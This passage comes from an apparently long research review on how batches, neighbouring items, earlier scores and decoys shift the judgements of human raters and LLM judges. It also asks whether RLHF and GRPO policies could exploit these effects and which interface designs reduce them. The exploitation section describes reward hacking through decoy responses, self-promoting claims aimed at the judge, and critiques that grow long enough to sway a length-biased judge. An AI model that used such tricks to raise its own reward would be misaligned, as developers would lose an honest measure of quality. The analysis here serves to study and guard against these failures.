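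AUROC, by contrast, falls roughly in proportion to $D$ itself. A batch effect with 10% of the variance would lower an AUROC of 0.80 by only about 0.01.

On the two ambiguous tasks, Xie and Alanwar estimated $D$ at 0.06 to 0.24. They derived these values from the changed decisions, so the formula's fit to them isn't evidence for it. Its predictions of other patterns are a better test. Across six batches, between 25% and 50% of items got both "yes" and "no" answers, depending on the model and task, and the formula's predictions of this share were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points. With fifteen batches, it predicted slightly too few such items, perhaps because some items are more sensitive to their neighbours than others.

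### Order, position and membership

To find out which features of a batch change decisions, Xie and Alanwar varied the items in the batch, the order of an item's neighbours, and the item's own position. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on harmful comments.

| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order and position, with the same neighbours | 12.8% |
| Neighbours and their order, with the same position | 13.0% |
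| Everything | 14.9% |

Changing the neighbours as well as the order and position raises the figure from 12.8% to 14.9%. The share due to membership alone is therefore

$$\frac{14.9 - 12.8}{14.9} \approx 14\%$$

The same calculation with 13.0% gives about 13% for position. Most of the remaining 73% or so comes from the order of the neighbours, and a small part comes from combinations of position and membership. Across the models and the two ambiguous tasks, membership's share ranged from almost nothing to this 14%.

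In a follow-up, the models graded each batch in nine different orders, which gave a more precise estimate. Membership accounted for 11% to 22% of the variance that batches added to the hidden scores. The measure that the researchers had chosen before the experiment gave higher figures, but they found that it overweighted the first position in a batch. Most of the set effect therefore comes from order, but some comes from membership.

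To reduce order effects, the models graded each batch in nine orders and took the majority decision. This required nine times as many grading runs, and 52% to 60% of the changes in decisions between random batches remained. One reason is that reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it. Another is that voting removes noise slowly, because a vote ignores how close each score was to the threshold. Xie and Alanwar calculate that 42% to 45% of the changes would remain even if batch membership had no effect.

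The majority vote over fifteen random batches disagreed with the model's decision on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases, compared with 11% to 20% for one batch. Voting over different batches should also average out the effect of which items are grouped together, so being in a batch at all seems to shift the decisions on some items consistently in one direction.

When a model's decision on an item graded alone differs from its decision in a batch, either may be wrong. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority decision across fifteen batches matched the human label in such cases more often than the single-item decision did. Xie and Alanwar nevertheless recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt. Some providers charge a tenth or less of the usual price for repeated instructions, so grading items singly can keep most of the saving from batching. Smaller batches help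 less, since even with five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those on single items.

### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

When a model grades a batch of 25 items, it reads them all before writing any verdicts. Its verdict on the twelfth item could therefore be influenced by the other 24 texts or by the eleven verdicts it has already written. The first item helps separate these influences because the model has not yet written any verdicts. When the order of the other items changed, only 4% of decisions on first items changed, compared with 10% to 12% at the other positions tested.

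Xie and Alanwar then separated the two influences directly by stopping a model just before it graded a chosen item, editing the text so far, and checking what it would write next. They did this for 200 items per task, placing each both in the middle and at the end of a batch.

| Edit | Decisions changed, ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch, original texts | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from another batch, original verdicts | 9–26% |
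| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Every earlier verdict one level lower, where possible | 8–54% |

Both influences are clearly real, but their strengths are hard to estimate. Replacing both usually changed fewer decisions than replacing just one, which suggests that a mismatch between the texts and their verdicts itself changes some decisions. The figures in the first two rows therefore probably include some changes that wouldn't occur in an ordinary batch.

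The table counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether a verdict moves towards the earlier ones or away from them. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, tested this for relevance labels by putting relevant or irrelevant documents before a fixed target. It found contrast, meaning that the target's label moved away from those of the earlier documents, as in the human experiment with twenty good or bad documents.

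### When batches improve agreement with people

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, deliberately have a model grade texts together. They noticed that people judge a text partly by comparing it with others, while a model that sees one text at a time has only the written criteria. In their method, GPT-4 analyses a batch of ten texts and then gives each one a score, which can be a decimal. Between rounds, a program uses the scores so far to form new batches that mix good and bad texts. Each text's final score is its average over five rounds.

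On a set of chatbot replies, these batch scores had an average correlation of 0.752 with human ratings. The best method that scored replies one at a time reached 0.700, even with worked examples in the prompt. Across four kinds of text, batch grading improved on the best existing method by an average of 10.5%, at 64% of the cost.

This comparison changes several things at once, including the instructions and the number of scores averaged. A cleaner test varied only the batch size, from one to ten, on 125 dialogues. GPT-4's agreement with people first rose with batch size and then fell, perhaps because the comparisons helped until there was too much material for the model to process well. The benefit also depends on the model, as GPT-3.5's correlation on these dialogues rose only from 0.696 to 0.706.

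Mixing texts of different quality in each batch mattered more than batching itself. The correlation was 0.752 with mixed batches, 0.731 with random ones and 0.671 when each batch held texts of similar quality. Range-frequency theory predicts this ordering, because it implies that scores from weak and strong batches can't safely be pooled. Yuan and colleagues also measured how far each batch's scores were above or below the same texts' averages over all rounds, and found that this bias was smallest in mixed batches.

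Their result is compatible with the unstable decisions that Xie and Alanwar found, because the correlation over a whole dataset can rise while many individual decisions change. Suppose a model's scores would have a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings if the batch had no effect. A batch effect that makes up 5% of the variance in scores lowers the correlation only to about 0.73, but if the cutoff is the median score, moving items to different batches changes about 10% of decisions. If comparing texts also improves the model's judgments enough to raise the correlation without the batch effect to 0.80, the correlation with the batch effect is 0.78. This is higher than the original 0.75, although about 10% of decisions still depend on the batch.

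Averaging scores over five independent batches would also reduce that 10%, to between 4% and 5%, because it keeps information that voting loses. Mixed and reshuffled batches may well be the better choice for ranking chatbots, which requires good average scores, but the instability matters more when deciding whether to remove one person's comment.

### Judges that see an earlier score

Developers often have a model revise its work until a judge passes it, and the judge may see the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested how seeing an earlier score affects the judge in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4.

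Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when given this note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

This may not be anchoring on the number itself. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 responded almost identically to earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9, as if only the earlier failure mattered. On a summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27. A judge that accepts the note also has some reason to mark the text down, because another judge's low score is evidence about quality, and the models had no way to tell that the number was random.

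The harm is clearer when human labels are the standard. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 marketing messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label, and 11.3% when it did. On 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. A warning to ignore earlier ratings seemed to prevent this loss, but it didn't improve the scores on the summary, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made those scores worse.

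The earlier judgement here is about the same text, as it was for Eickhoff's workers who guessed before reading, so this isn't a set effect. It would be one if the model were influenced by verdicts it had just written about other items in its batch.

There is less evidence about decoys. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gave older models choices between products described by price and quality, much like the beers in the 1982 experiment. For one version of Mistral, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 24 points when the target was the expensive product, but lowered it by 3 points when the target was the cheap one. For the original GPT-3, the share fell by 15 to 17 points. It may simply have chosen almost at random, since adding a third option lowers a random share from 50% to 33%. Choosing products is also less like preference labelling than the test in which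 swapping a third response sometimes reversed two Llama judges' rankings.

### What applies to human raters

The same calculation of changed decisions applies to people choosing between two responses, because the rater also uses a threshold, picking A if the difference in quality seems to be above zero. If the interface randomly decides which response is A, the median difference is also zero, and decisions change most easily when the threshold is at the median. So if earlier items in the session account for 1% of the variance in how raters see these differences, and the differences are normally distributed, about 4.5% of choices would change in another session.

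The percentages from these experiments don't transfer to human raters. A model reads the whole batch before giving its first label, whereas a person who rates items one at a time hasn't seen the later ones. People also get tired and carry a standard from one session to the next, while a model starts afresh with each prompt. When votes are combined, nine from one model share that model's biases, but nine people who see the items in different orders have partly different biases.

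Human labels are also noisier, as the workers who compared Alpaca's responses showed. A researcher can't simply show the same person the items again alongside different ones, because people may remember their answers. Repeating the decomposition with people would require separate groups of raters for each arrangement, and at least two groups who see the same arrangement, to measure how much raters disagree even when the arrangement doesn't change.

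## Whether a policy can exploit set effects

A policy exploits a set effect when training teaches it to produce responses that earn good labels because of the responses shown beside them, rather than because they are better. No published experiment appears to have shown a policy learning to do this from human labels. The available evidence comes from AI judges and from reward models trained on deliberately wrong labels. Working out which responses training would reinforce also helps.

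A policy's opportunity to exploit set effects depends on where sets enter the training process. In the standard method, a fixed reward model scores each response alone, so set effects reach the policy only through the labels used to train the reward model. When developers collect labels in rounds, the policy also writes the responses that people compare in the next round. In some recent training runs, a judge reads several of the policy's responses together, so each response's score can depend directly on the other responses.

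### A fixed reward model

A policy trained against a fixed reward model can't raise a response's score by changing what appears beside it. It can only produce more of the features that labellers favoured because of the sets they saw. Suppose labellers often saw an answer with numbered steps next to a botched version of the same answer, and the contrast made the good version look better. The reward model would score numbered steps too highly, and the policy would write more of them. The policy would gain nothing from writing botched versions, because labellers rejected those.

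Exploiting set effects would be reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the most common form as amplifying superficial traits that go with high scores, such as excessive length. A developer who finds such a trait can't easily tell whether set effects caused it, since labellers might like a trait such as numbered steps whatever other responses are shown. Finding out would require labels of the same responses in different sets, which preference datasets rarely contain. Policies could therefore commonly exploit set effects without anyone having identified it.

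### A policy that writes the next round's responses

Training against a reward model changes which responses the policy produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the policy may come to favour outputs that were rare or absent in the original data, and compares this to a feedback loop. If people then label the new outputs, the policy partly determines which responses they see together.

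Ordinary training gives a response no credit for its effect on later labels, so a policy wouldn't learn to produce weak responses now to look better in the next round. The policy could still drift if a set effect favours one style. It would write more in that style, which would change the next round's sets and may strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Judges that compare responses during training

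Many developers now train with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

*GRRM* (2026) points out that training reinforces a response only if it beats its group's average. When a judge scores each response separately, the other responses in the group affect how strongly training reinforces it, but not its score. They can also change its score if the judge reads several responses together.

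NVIDIA has used several versions of this. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a judge model compared each one with the next, in a ring. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. A response's reward was its average score across its two comparisons, so it depended partly on which responses were next to it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compared every pair, which gave all the responses in a group nearly the same opponents. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared every response with one fixed response from another company's model, so the policy could not influence the opponent.

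Other judges rank a whole group at once. One method in *Voting with the Graph* (2025) gives the best response a reward of 1 and the worst −1, and spaces the rest evenly between them. In a group of eight, neighbouring ranks are 0.29 apart however similar the responses are, so a set effect that swaps two neighbouring responses of almost equal quality changes each one's reward by 0.29.

Developers have good reasons to accept this risk. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that as a policy improves, its responses become more alike and their separate scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Random variation in the judge's scores can then be as large as the real differences. Ranking can be steadier. When a judge repeatedly assessed the same responses in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), rewards varied 37.6% less if it ranked them together. However, this test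 couldn't detect set effects because the group never changed.

Training on comparisons also seems to produce better policies. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, had a judge pick winners from small, shuffled groups over several rounds. Their best policy scored 55.1 on a test of long research reports, compared with 50.7 for the best policy trained on separate scores. *RankBuffer* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.8 points across four tests from ranking responses against a stored scale. In each paper's main results, however, the same model was the judge in training and in the final test, so a policy that had learned that judge's weaknesses would have done well in both.

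*RankBuffer* also lets the policy influence its own comparisons, because some of its earlier responses become part of the scale for later ones. When the scale started with responses from other models, updating it during training raised the average test score from 55.0 to 57.3. When the scale started with the policy's own responses, updating it lowered the score from 56.5 to 55.3. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that a policy gained from controlling the scale.

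A second text beside an answer can make a judge either harder or easier to hack. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge read only the answer, its approval kept rising even after the share of correct answers began to fall. When it also read a short critique written by the model being trained, its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. But in preliminary experiments with no limit on length, the critiques grew much longer and led the judge, which favoured long texts, to reject almost every answer.

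This doesn't test whether a policy can exploit the other responses in its group, because a critique isn't a competing answer. Tripathi and colleagues found that restyled responses swayed model judges more when the judges compared pairs than when they scored each response separately. Their test in which they swapped a third response also suggests that such judges have set effects. But they didn't train a policy against those judges.

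Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) that comparisons are harder to hack than separate scores, because the outputs a policy has to beat improve as it does. They trained a small model to write fiction, rewarding each story by the share of the other stories in its group that it beat. The trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, while a version trained on separate scores won 57.5%. Human readers preferred its stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, so the gain probably didn't come only from fooling an AI judge. But the method also added a new judging criterion every 100 steps, so it isn't clear how much the comparisons contributed.

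Their argument is also weaker than it first appears. If every story in a group uses the same trick, none of them gains from it, but this is also true in GRPO when stories are scored separately, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Comparisons do remove the ceiling that full marks put on a separate score, since a story that wins by being more dramatic than its rivals can always be made more dramatic. This lets useful improvement continue for longer, but it could also let a policy keep pushing a trick further.

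### When a decoy pays

A decoy raises the score of the response it resembles. Whether a policy learns to produce decoys depends on which responses are rewarded for that increase. The following example illustrates the reasoning with invented numbers, not experimental results.

Suppose a policy writes each response independently, and a judge gives responses A and B a 5 each. Adding a flawed copy of A leads the judge to raise A to 6 and give the copy a 2, so the group's average falls from 5 to 4.33.

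| Response | Score without the copy | Score with the copy | Difference from the new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | +1.67 |
| B | 5 | 5 | +0.67 |
| Flawed copy of A | – | 2 | −2.33 |

Training makes A more likely and its flawed copy much less likely. A got an extra point because of the copy, but training attributes that point to A itself. As flawed copies become rare, A's advantage over B disappears.

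A style can benefit from set effects for a while if the policy can't easily avoid writing flawed versions of it. Suppose a group has one B, one flawed A and several intact As, and the contrast with the flawed A raises each intact A's score by one point. If the flawed A scores 3 points below normal, the gains and losses cancel with three intact As, and A's style has a net gain of one point with four. Training still discourages the flaw, so the advantage lasts only until the policy learns to write in that style without it. One point per intact A is also a generous assumption, because decoy effects in people are unreliable.

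Crediting each response separately doesn't prevent tricks that raise a response's own rank. An answer about inheritance could warn that "most answers forget the tax rules", which would make a judge look for that omission in the other answers. If the warning raises that answer's rank, training will reinforce it whether or not it is true.

Training can reinforce decoys if it rewards the whole set of replies. For example, software might offer a customer-service agent several replies in one output. If training rewards only the reply the agent sends, a clumsy reply that nobody sends gets no reward. But if it rewards the whole output whenever the agent accepts any reply, the clumsy reply is reinforced too. Suppose agents accept one of two good replies 60% of the time, and adding a clumsy copy of one raises this to 66% by making the choice look easier. Outputs with the copy then get more reward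 on average, so training makes them more common.

A useful third reply might raise acceptance to 70%, and training would then favour it over the decoy. The decoy has a clearer advantage when the reward depends on which option people accept. If a company rewards its sales assistant only when customers choose the expensive plan, a decoy could increase sales of that plan, whereas a useful third plan could reduce them. Subscription plans are also described by prices and numerical limits, and decoy effects in people have been strongest with this kind of description.

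Some training methods already reward models for producing sets. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), a model solves three problems in one output and earns a single reward based largely on how many it gets right. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains a model to recommend whole lists of items, although it credits each position separately. Adding a decoy doesn't help the model under either method, because its rewards depend on whether answers match known solutions or recommendations match items that people had named, and a weak item can't change whether another item matches.

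A judge that chose between the options would be more vulnerable. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that adding an inferior candidate could shift older GPT models' choices between two others, although the effect depended heavily on the inferior candidate's exact qualifications.

Optimising a joint score can also favour a pattern across items that has nothing to do with their quality. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used a language model to locate the first mistake in each of several solutions, by searching for the set of locations that the model scored highest jointly. The score could be far too high when every solution was assigned the same location, regardless of where the mistakes were. The example did not involve a policy.

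A policy also has to produce a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. In one run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a policy trained against a judge with a known loophole never learned to exploit it, and only 5 of its 76,800 responses fitted the loophole. A policy would find decoys more easily, because a model that has to offer several options will often produce a weaker copy of one of them by accident.

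### What wrong labels do to a reward model

A set effect can harm training by making labels wrong, even if no policy exploits it. Wu (2026) measured the harm from wrong labels in *Aligning to Illusions* by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of about 160,000 response pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, then training two small reward models on the result. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in 8,552 test pairs with their original labels.

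The gap halved for the smaller model when Wu swapped 16% of the labels, and for the larger model when Wu swapped 33%. Accuracy hardly changed, with the smaller model picking the chosen response 2.5 percentage points less often when 20% of labels were swapped and 4.5 points less often when 30% were.

Wu treats this as damage that the usual accuracy check fails to detect. Some of it is less serious than it sounds, because random swaps shrink preferences without reversing them. If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, and a share $s$ of the labels are swapped, the share of labels that favour A becomes

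$$p' = 0.5 + (1 - 2s)(p - 0.5)$$

With 30% of labels swapped, a 70% preference for A becomes 58%, so A still wins. Accuracy stayed high partly because most of the order survived. The rest did not, because a limited amount of noisy data leads to mistakes. At that swap rate, the smaller model disagreed with its clean version on about 20% of test pairs, and the correlation between its scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

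The effect of wrong labels depended heavily on which pairs they were in. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest gaps between the two responses or the pairs with the smallest. The smaller model disagreed with its clean version on 23% of test pairs when the large-gap labels were swapped and on 40% when the small-gap labels were. Swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information, produced 44% disagreement. Errors in the small-gap pairs therefore nearly destroyed the signal, while those in the large-gap pairs left it largely intact.

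Set effects should also be largest when two items have similar scores. Suppose the other items on the screen add 0.4 to the Bradley-Terry score difference in A's favour. If A and B are equal, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. If A is already 3 points ahead, it rises only from 95% to 97%. A shift of this size can make A the favourite only if A was behind by less than 0.4 points.

Model judges have a similar weakness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that they often reversed their choices on repeated trials when their separate scores for the two responses were almost equal. Zhang and colleagues found that responses grow more alike during training, which suggests that close pairs, and therefore set effects, will become more common as a policy improves.

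Wu's figures probably overstate the harm from set effects, though. Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs, while set effects would reverse only some of them, and not always in the same direction. A single mistake between two almost equal responses also does little harm, but many such mistakes that favour the same feature teach the reward model to reward that feature everywhere. Accuracy checks would be unlikely to catch this bias, since a developer's test labels usually come from the same kind of screen as the training labels and contain the same bias.

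Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models could still select good responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and the clean reward model scored the selected responses. Selection helped less as the share of swapped labels grew. With half the labels swapped, the selected responses were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as it chose from more responses.

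Chance alone would produce the rising scores, since the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. The scores are still a warning that a developer can't judge progress from the reward alone. Wu didn't train a policy against the corrupted models, so the experiment doesn't show what further damage a policy could do by learning to exploit their errors.

### The swapped-choice experiment

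Wu also ran an experiment in which 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the choices, workers saw the response they had rejected on the next page, under a heading that said they had selected it, and were asked to justify the choice. They pointed out the switch in only 9% of these 200 trials. This result could easily be mistaken for evidence of set effects.

Wu never changed which responses a worker compared, so this isn't a set effect. The switch came after the worker had chosen, and it tested whether people notice a false record of their choice. An ordinary labelling interface would have saved the original click, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong. In 34.5% of the switched trials, the worker's reasons matched the response they had originally chosen, and in 21% they matched the substitute. Most of the remaining reasons were too vague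 to match either.

In the experiment, the workers' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly. Weak preferences would be the easiest for a different set to change, but testing that would require showing the same pair alongside different items.

### Whether random sets average the bias out

A sceptic could accept that set effects change individual labels and still expect them to do little harm in training. If each response appears in many random sets, it will sometimes have flattering company and sometimes unflattering company. Suppose the label of response $i$ in set $S$ is

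$$y = q_i + b(i, S) + \text{noise}$$

where $q_i$ is the label it deserves and $b(i, S)$ is the set effect. With enough labels, the average for response $i$ is $q_i + \bar{b}_i$, where $\bar{b}_i$ is its average set effect. If this average is the same for every response, it cancels out of every comparison.

Showing responses in random sets keeps many of the effects found in earlier experiments from favoring one response over another. If one outstanding response lowers the ratings of everything else on its screen, and every other response is equally likely to appear beside it, none of the others is at a disadvantage relative to the rest. Under range-frequency theory, a better response also gets a higher average rating over random sets, although the gaps between averages may be wrong.

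Decoy effects also cancel in a balanced pool. Suppose a flawed copy of A raises A's score difference over B by 0.4, about the size of the average decoy effect in the 1982 consumer experiment, and a flawed copy of B lowers it by 0.4. If each kind of copy appears on 10% of screens, the average change in the score difference is zero.

If flawed copies of A appear on 20% of screens and flawed copies of B on only 5%, A gains an average of about

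$$0.20 \times 0.4 - 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.06$$

Collecting more labels won't remove this bias. It is small, giving A 51.5% of the choices when B is equally good, but training can magnify it. By the formula in Halpern and colleagues' survey, a policy that starts out writing A and B equally often would end up writing A about 65% of the time if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak ($\beta = 10$).

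If the next round has flawed copies in proportion to these new shares, they will appear on 26% of screens for A and 3.5% for B, and A's undeserved gain will grow from 0.06 to 0.09. These numbers are again only illustrative. But the flawed copies also lose their own comparisons, so training makes them rarer. Whether they become more or less common overall depends on how easily the policy can learn to avoid the flaw. The sceptic's argument also fails for near-duplicates that split votes, because the policy that writes them determines how often they appear.

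Even perfectly random sets can't remove a bias that favours the same feature in all of them. If an assertive answer looks better beside almost any neutral one, $\bar{b}_i$ is higher for assertive answers, and averaging over more sets makes the estimate of that bias more precise without reducing the bias. This is probably the easiest kind of set effect for a policy to exploit, because the benefit goes to the assertive response itself.

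Averaging also takes many labels, and a response in GRPO usually gets only a few comparisons before training moves on. Yang and colleagues tried to improve their rewards by repeating the tournament up to eight times with new random groups. If random grouping only added noise, more repeats should have steadily improved the results. With groups of four, the test scores after the second pass through the data were 53.1, 53.6, 46.0, 50.3 and 55.1 for one, two, three, four and eight repeats. Differences between training runs could easily hide a steady improvement, so these scores are weak evidence that random grouping does more than add noise. Yang and colleagues also warn that the reward curve can't be used to judge progress, because the responses in each comparison keep changing.

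## Interface designs that reduce set effects

To reduce the set effects that remain when sets are chosen at random, a developer has to change what raters see, what they are asked, or how their labels are processed. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from speech, translation and simple games, and little of it is based on direct measurements of set effects.

### One response at a time

Showing one response per screen removes the influence of other responses on the same screen, including decoys, but the rest of the session still affects the rating. Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners heard one recording at a time, yet one voice scored about 0.4 points lower among 11 good systems than among 23.

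In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) studied repeated judgements from WMT, an annual translation contest. In some of its tests, annotators saw one sentence per screen, in random order, and scored it from 0 to 100. When they scored the same sentence twice, the average change was close to zero, though individual scores changed by as much as 100 points. The near-zero average doesn't rule out set effects, because random neighbouring sentences would raise some scores and lower others.

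In the 2022 contest, annotators scored sentences within a passage. To check the annotators' attention, the organisers repeated some passages with random text inserted into a few sentences. Unaltered sentences that came after an altered one scored 1.9 points lower than in the original passage, while those before the first altered one hardly changed. Part of this drop may be justified, since a translated sentence has to fit its passage. But it also suggests that attention checks can distort the genuine labels around them, so a developer should probably put the checks on separate screens.

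The main cost of separate screens is lost information, because raters can't use one answer to spot what another leaves out.

### Finer scales and described scale points

Adding rating categories takes almost no extra work. Experiments by Parducci and by Mellers and Birnbaum showed that it weakens set effects but does not remove them.

Describing the scale points could help by giving raters a reference other than the neighbouring items, as the exam's range did for the students in Hsee and colleagues' study. WMT's 2022 slider combined both remedies. It ran from 0 to 100 with seven tick marks, four of which had descriptions, from "nonsense" to "perfect meaning and grammar".

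People still used this slider very differently. Knowles and Lo compared 17 English–Japanese annotators who had scored the same sentences in the same order. One never gave a score below 52, although most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another used only 13 of the 101 possible values, nearly all close to a tick mark, so a scale with many values does not guarantee fine-grained scores.

These are differences between people, so they don't show whether the descriptions made scores less dependent on neighbouring sentences. Descriptions should work best when a rater can check them against the response. For example, a rater can check whether an answer "contains a factual error" regardless of what else is on the screen, but a "good" answer may look worse beside a better one.

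### Reference items

A reference item is a fixed item that appears in every set to keep the scale steady. MUSHRA, a standard format for listening tests, uses several. In *ODAQ* (Torcoli, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 26 expert listeners in Germany and the United States scored audio from 0 to 100. Each screen included the clean original, two muffled versions of it, and five versions damaged in other ways or to different degrees.

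The reference items revealed a mismatch between the two laboratories' ratings but did not give them a common scale. American listeners scored the muffled versions about 6 to 12 points higher than German listeners did, perhaps because they understood the quality labels differently. But the two groups gave almost identical scores to samples with gaps in their frequencies, so subtracting a fixed 6 to 12 points from every American score would have created a difference on those samples.

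Listeners at both laboratories heard the same samples, so comparing the laboratories doesn't test set effects. In Lechler and Balić's study, however, codec scores fell when the low-quality reference item improved, so changing the reference items makes old and new scores hard to compare.

Range-frequency theory predicts how much reference items should reduce set effects. The table gives the predicted rating, from 1 to 7, for a response of quality 60 shown beside three weak or three strong responses, with $w = 0.5$.

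| Other responses | No reference items | Reference items of quality 20 and 100 | Reference items of quality 20, 35, 85 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 70, 80, 90 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Difference | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Adding two reference items to each set removes most of the difference because both sets then have the same range. The response's rank still differs between the sets, since it beats three of its neighbours in one and none in the other. Adding two more reference items helps only a little, and the rater then has to read eight responses instead of the original four.

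For AI responses, someone also has to supply a good and a bad answer for every prompt. A bad answer that closely resembles one of the real responses could act as a decoy.

### Shared calibration sets

Reference items take up space on every screen. Designers can instead have every rater score the same set of items once, and use those scores to adjust the rest. WMT did this in 2022 with about 100 sentences for each of six language pairs.

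The usual adjustment subtracts a rater's average $\mu$ from each score $x$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

WMT has sometimes computed a rater's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ separately for each batch of 100 to 200 sentences. Suppose a rater gives one sentence 80 in a batch that averages 70, and another sentence 80 in a stronger batch that averages 85. If the standard deviation is 10 in both batches, the adjusted scores are 1 and −0.5. The adjustment treats a difference between the batches as a difference in the rater's strictness. In the worst case that Knowles and Lo found, the rank correlation between an annotator's original and adjusted scores was only 0.76.

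With a shared calibration set, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the same items for everyone and stay fixed, so the two 80s remain equal. This corrects for strict and lenient raters without adding a new dependence on the batch. But if the stronger batch had made the rater harsher, that set effect would remain. The adjustment also cannot make people agree. The typical rank correlation between two annotators on the calibration sentences ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech.

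Scoring the calibration set first might also give raters a shared idea of what to expect. Knowles and Lo couldn't test this, and it isn't clear how long the benefit would last if later batches were better or worse.

The calibration set takes up a smaller share of each annotator's work when they score more sentences. It was about 3% of the total for the typical English–Chinese annotator, who scored 3,600 other sentences, and about 11% for English–Japanese.

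### Two responses side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professional translators judge more consistently when they see two translations at once. The translators used three methods: marking the errors in one translation, marking the errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation under every method.

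When two translations contain the same error, a fair judge should mark it in both. The table shows how often translators marked the same words, and how well they agreed on which translation was better (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance).

| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Same error marked in both, translations seen separately | 27% | 45% |
| Same error marked in both, translations seen side by side | 68% | 79% |
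| Agreement, marking errors separately | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Agreement, marking errors side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Agreement, choosing only | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Consistency rose by about 20 points even between translations that never appeared together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the translators' standards. Practice could also explain some of the gain, because the translators had marked the translations shown separately a year earlier.

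Side-by-side display also had a useful set effect, because it exposed real faults. Translators marked 3,027 major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English translations, up from 2,120. They had already marked some of these under a different label, but a sample included many they had missed.

Song and colleagues think that side-by-side marking doesn't change a system's overall score. Their evidence is that one system got almost the same standardised scores, −0.29 and −0.31, when they paired it with two different partners. But the partners were also almost equally good, scoring −0.35 and −0.32, so there was little reason to expect a difference. A stronger test would pair the same system with one excellent partner and one poor one.

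Marking errors in translations side by side took about 20% more time per translation than marking each translation separately, while choosing between translations without marking errors took about 60% less. For AI responses, side-by-side display may also make raters more likely to favor flattering or assertive responses, as it did with the model judges Tripathi and colleagues tested.

### Ratings combined with comparisons

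Comparisons avoid drift in how people use a rating scale, but they don't show whether two responses are both good or both bad. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with ratings. In the study, 15 experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs.

The experts agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. It was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each kind of judgement.

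To combine the ratings and comparisons, the team first scored each painting from the comparisons. They then used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to place all the scores on the 1-to-5 scale. Two formulas for scoring the comparisons gave results that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the ratings.

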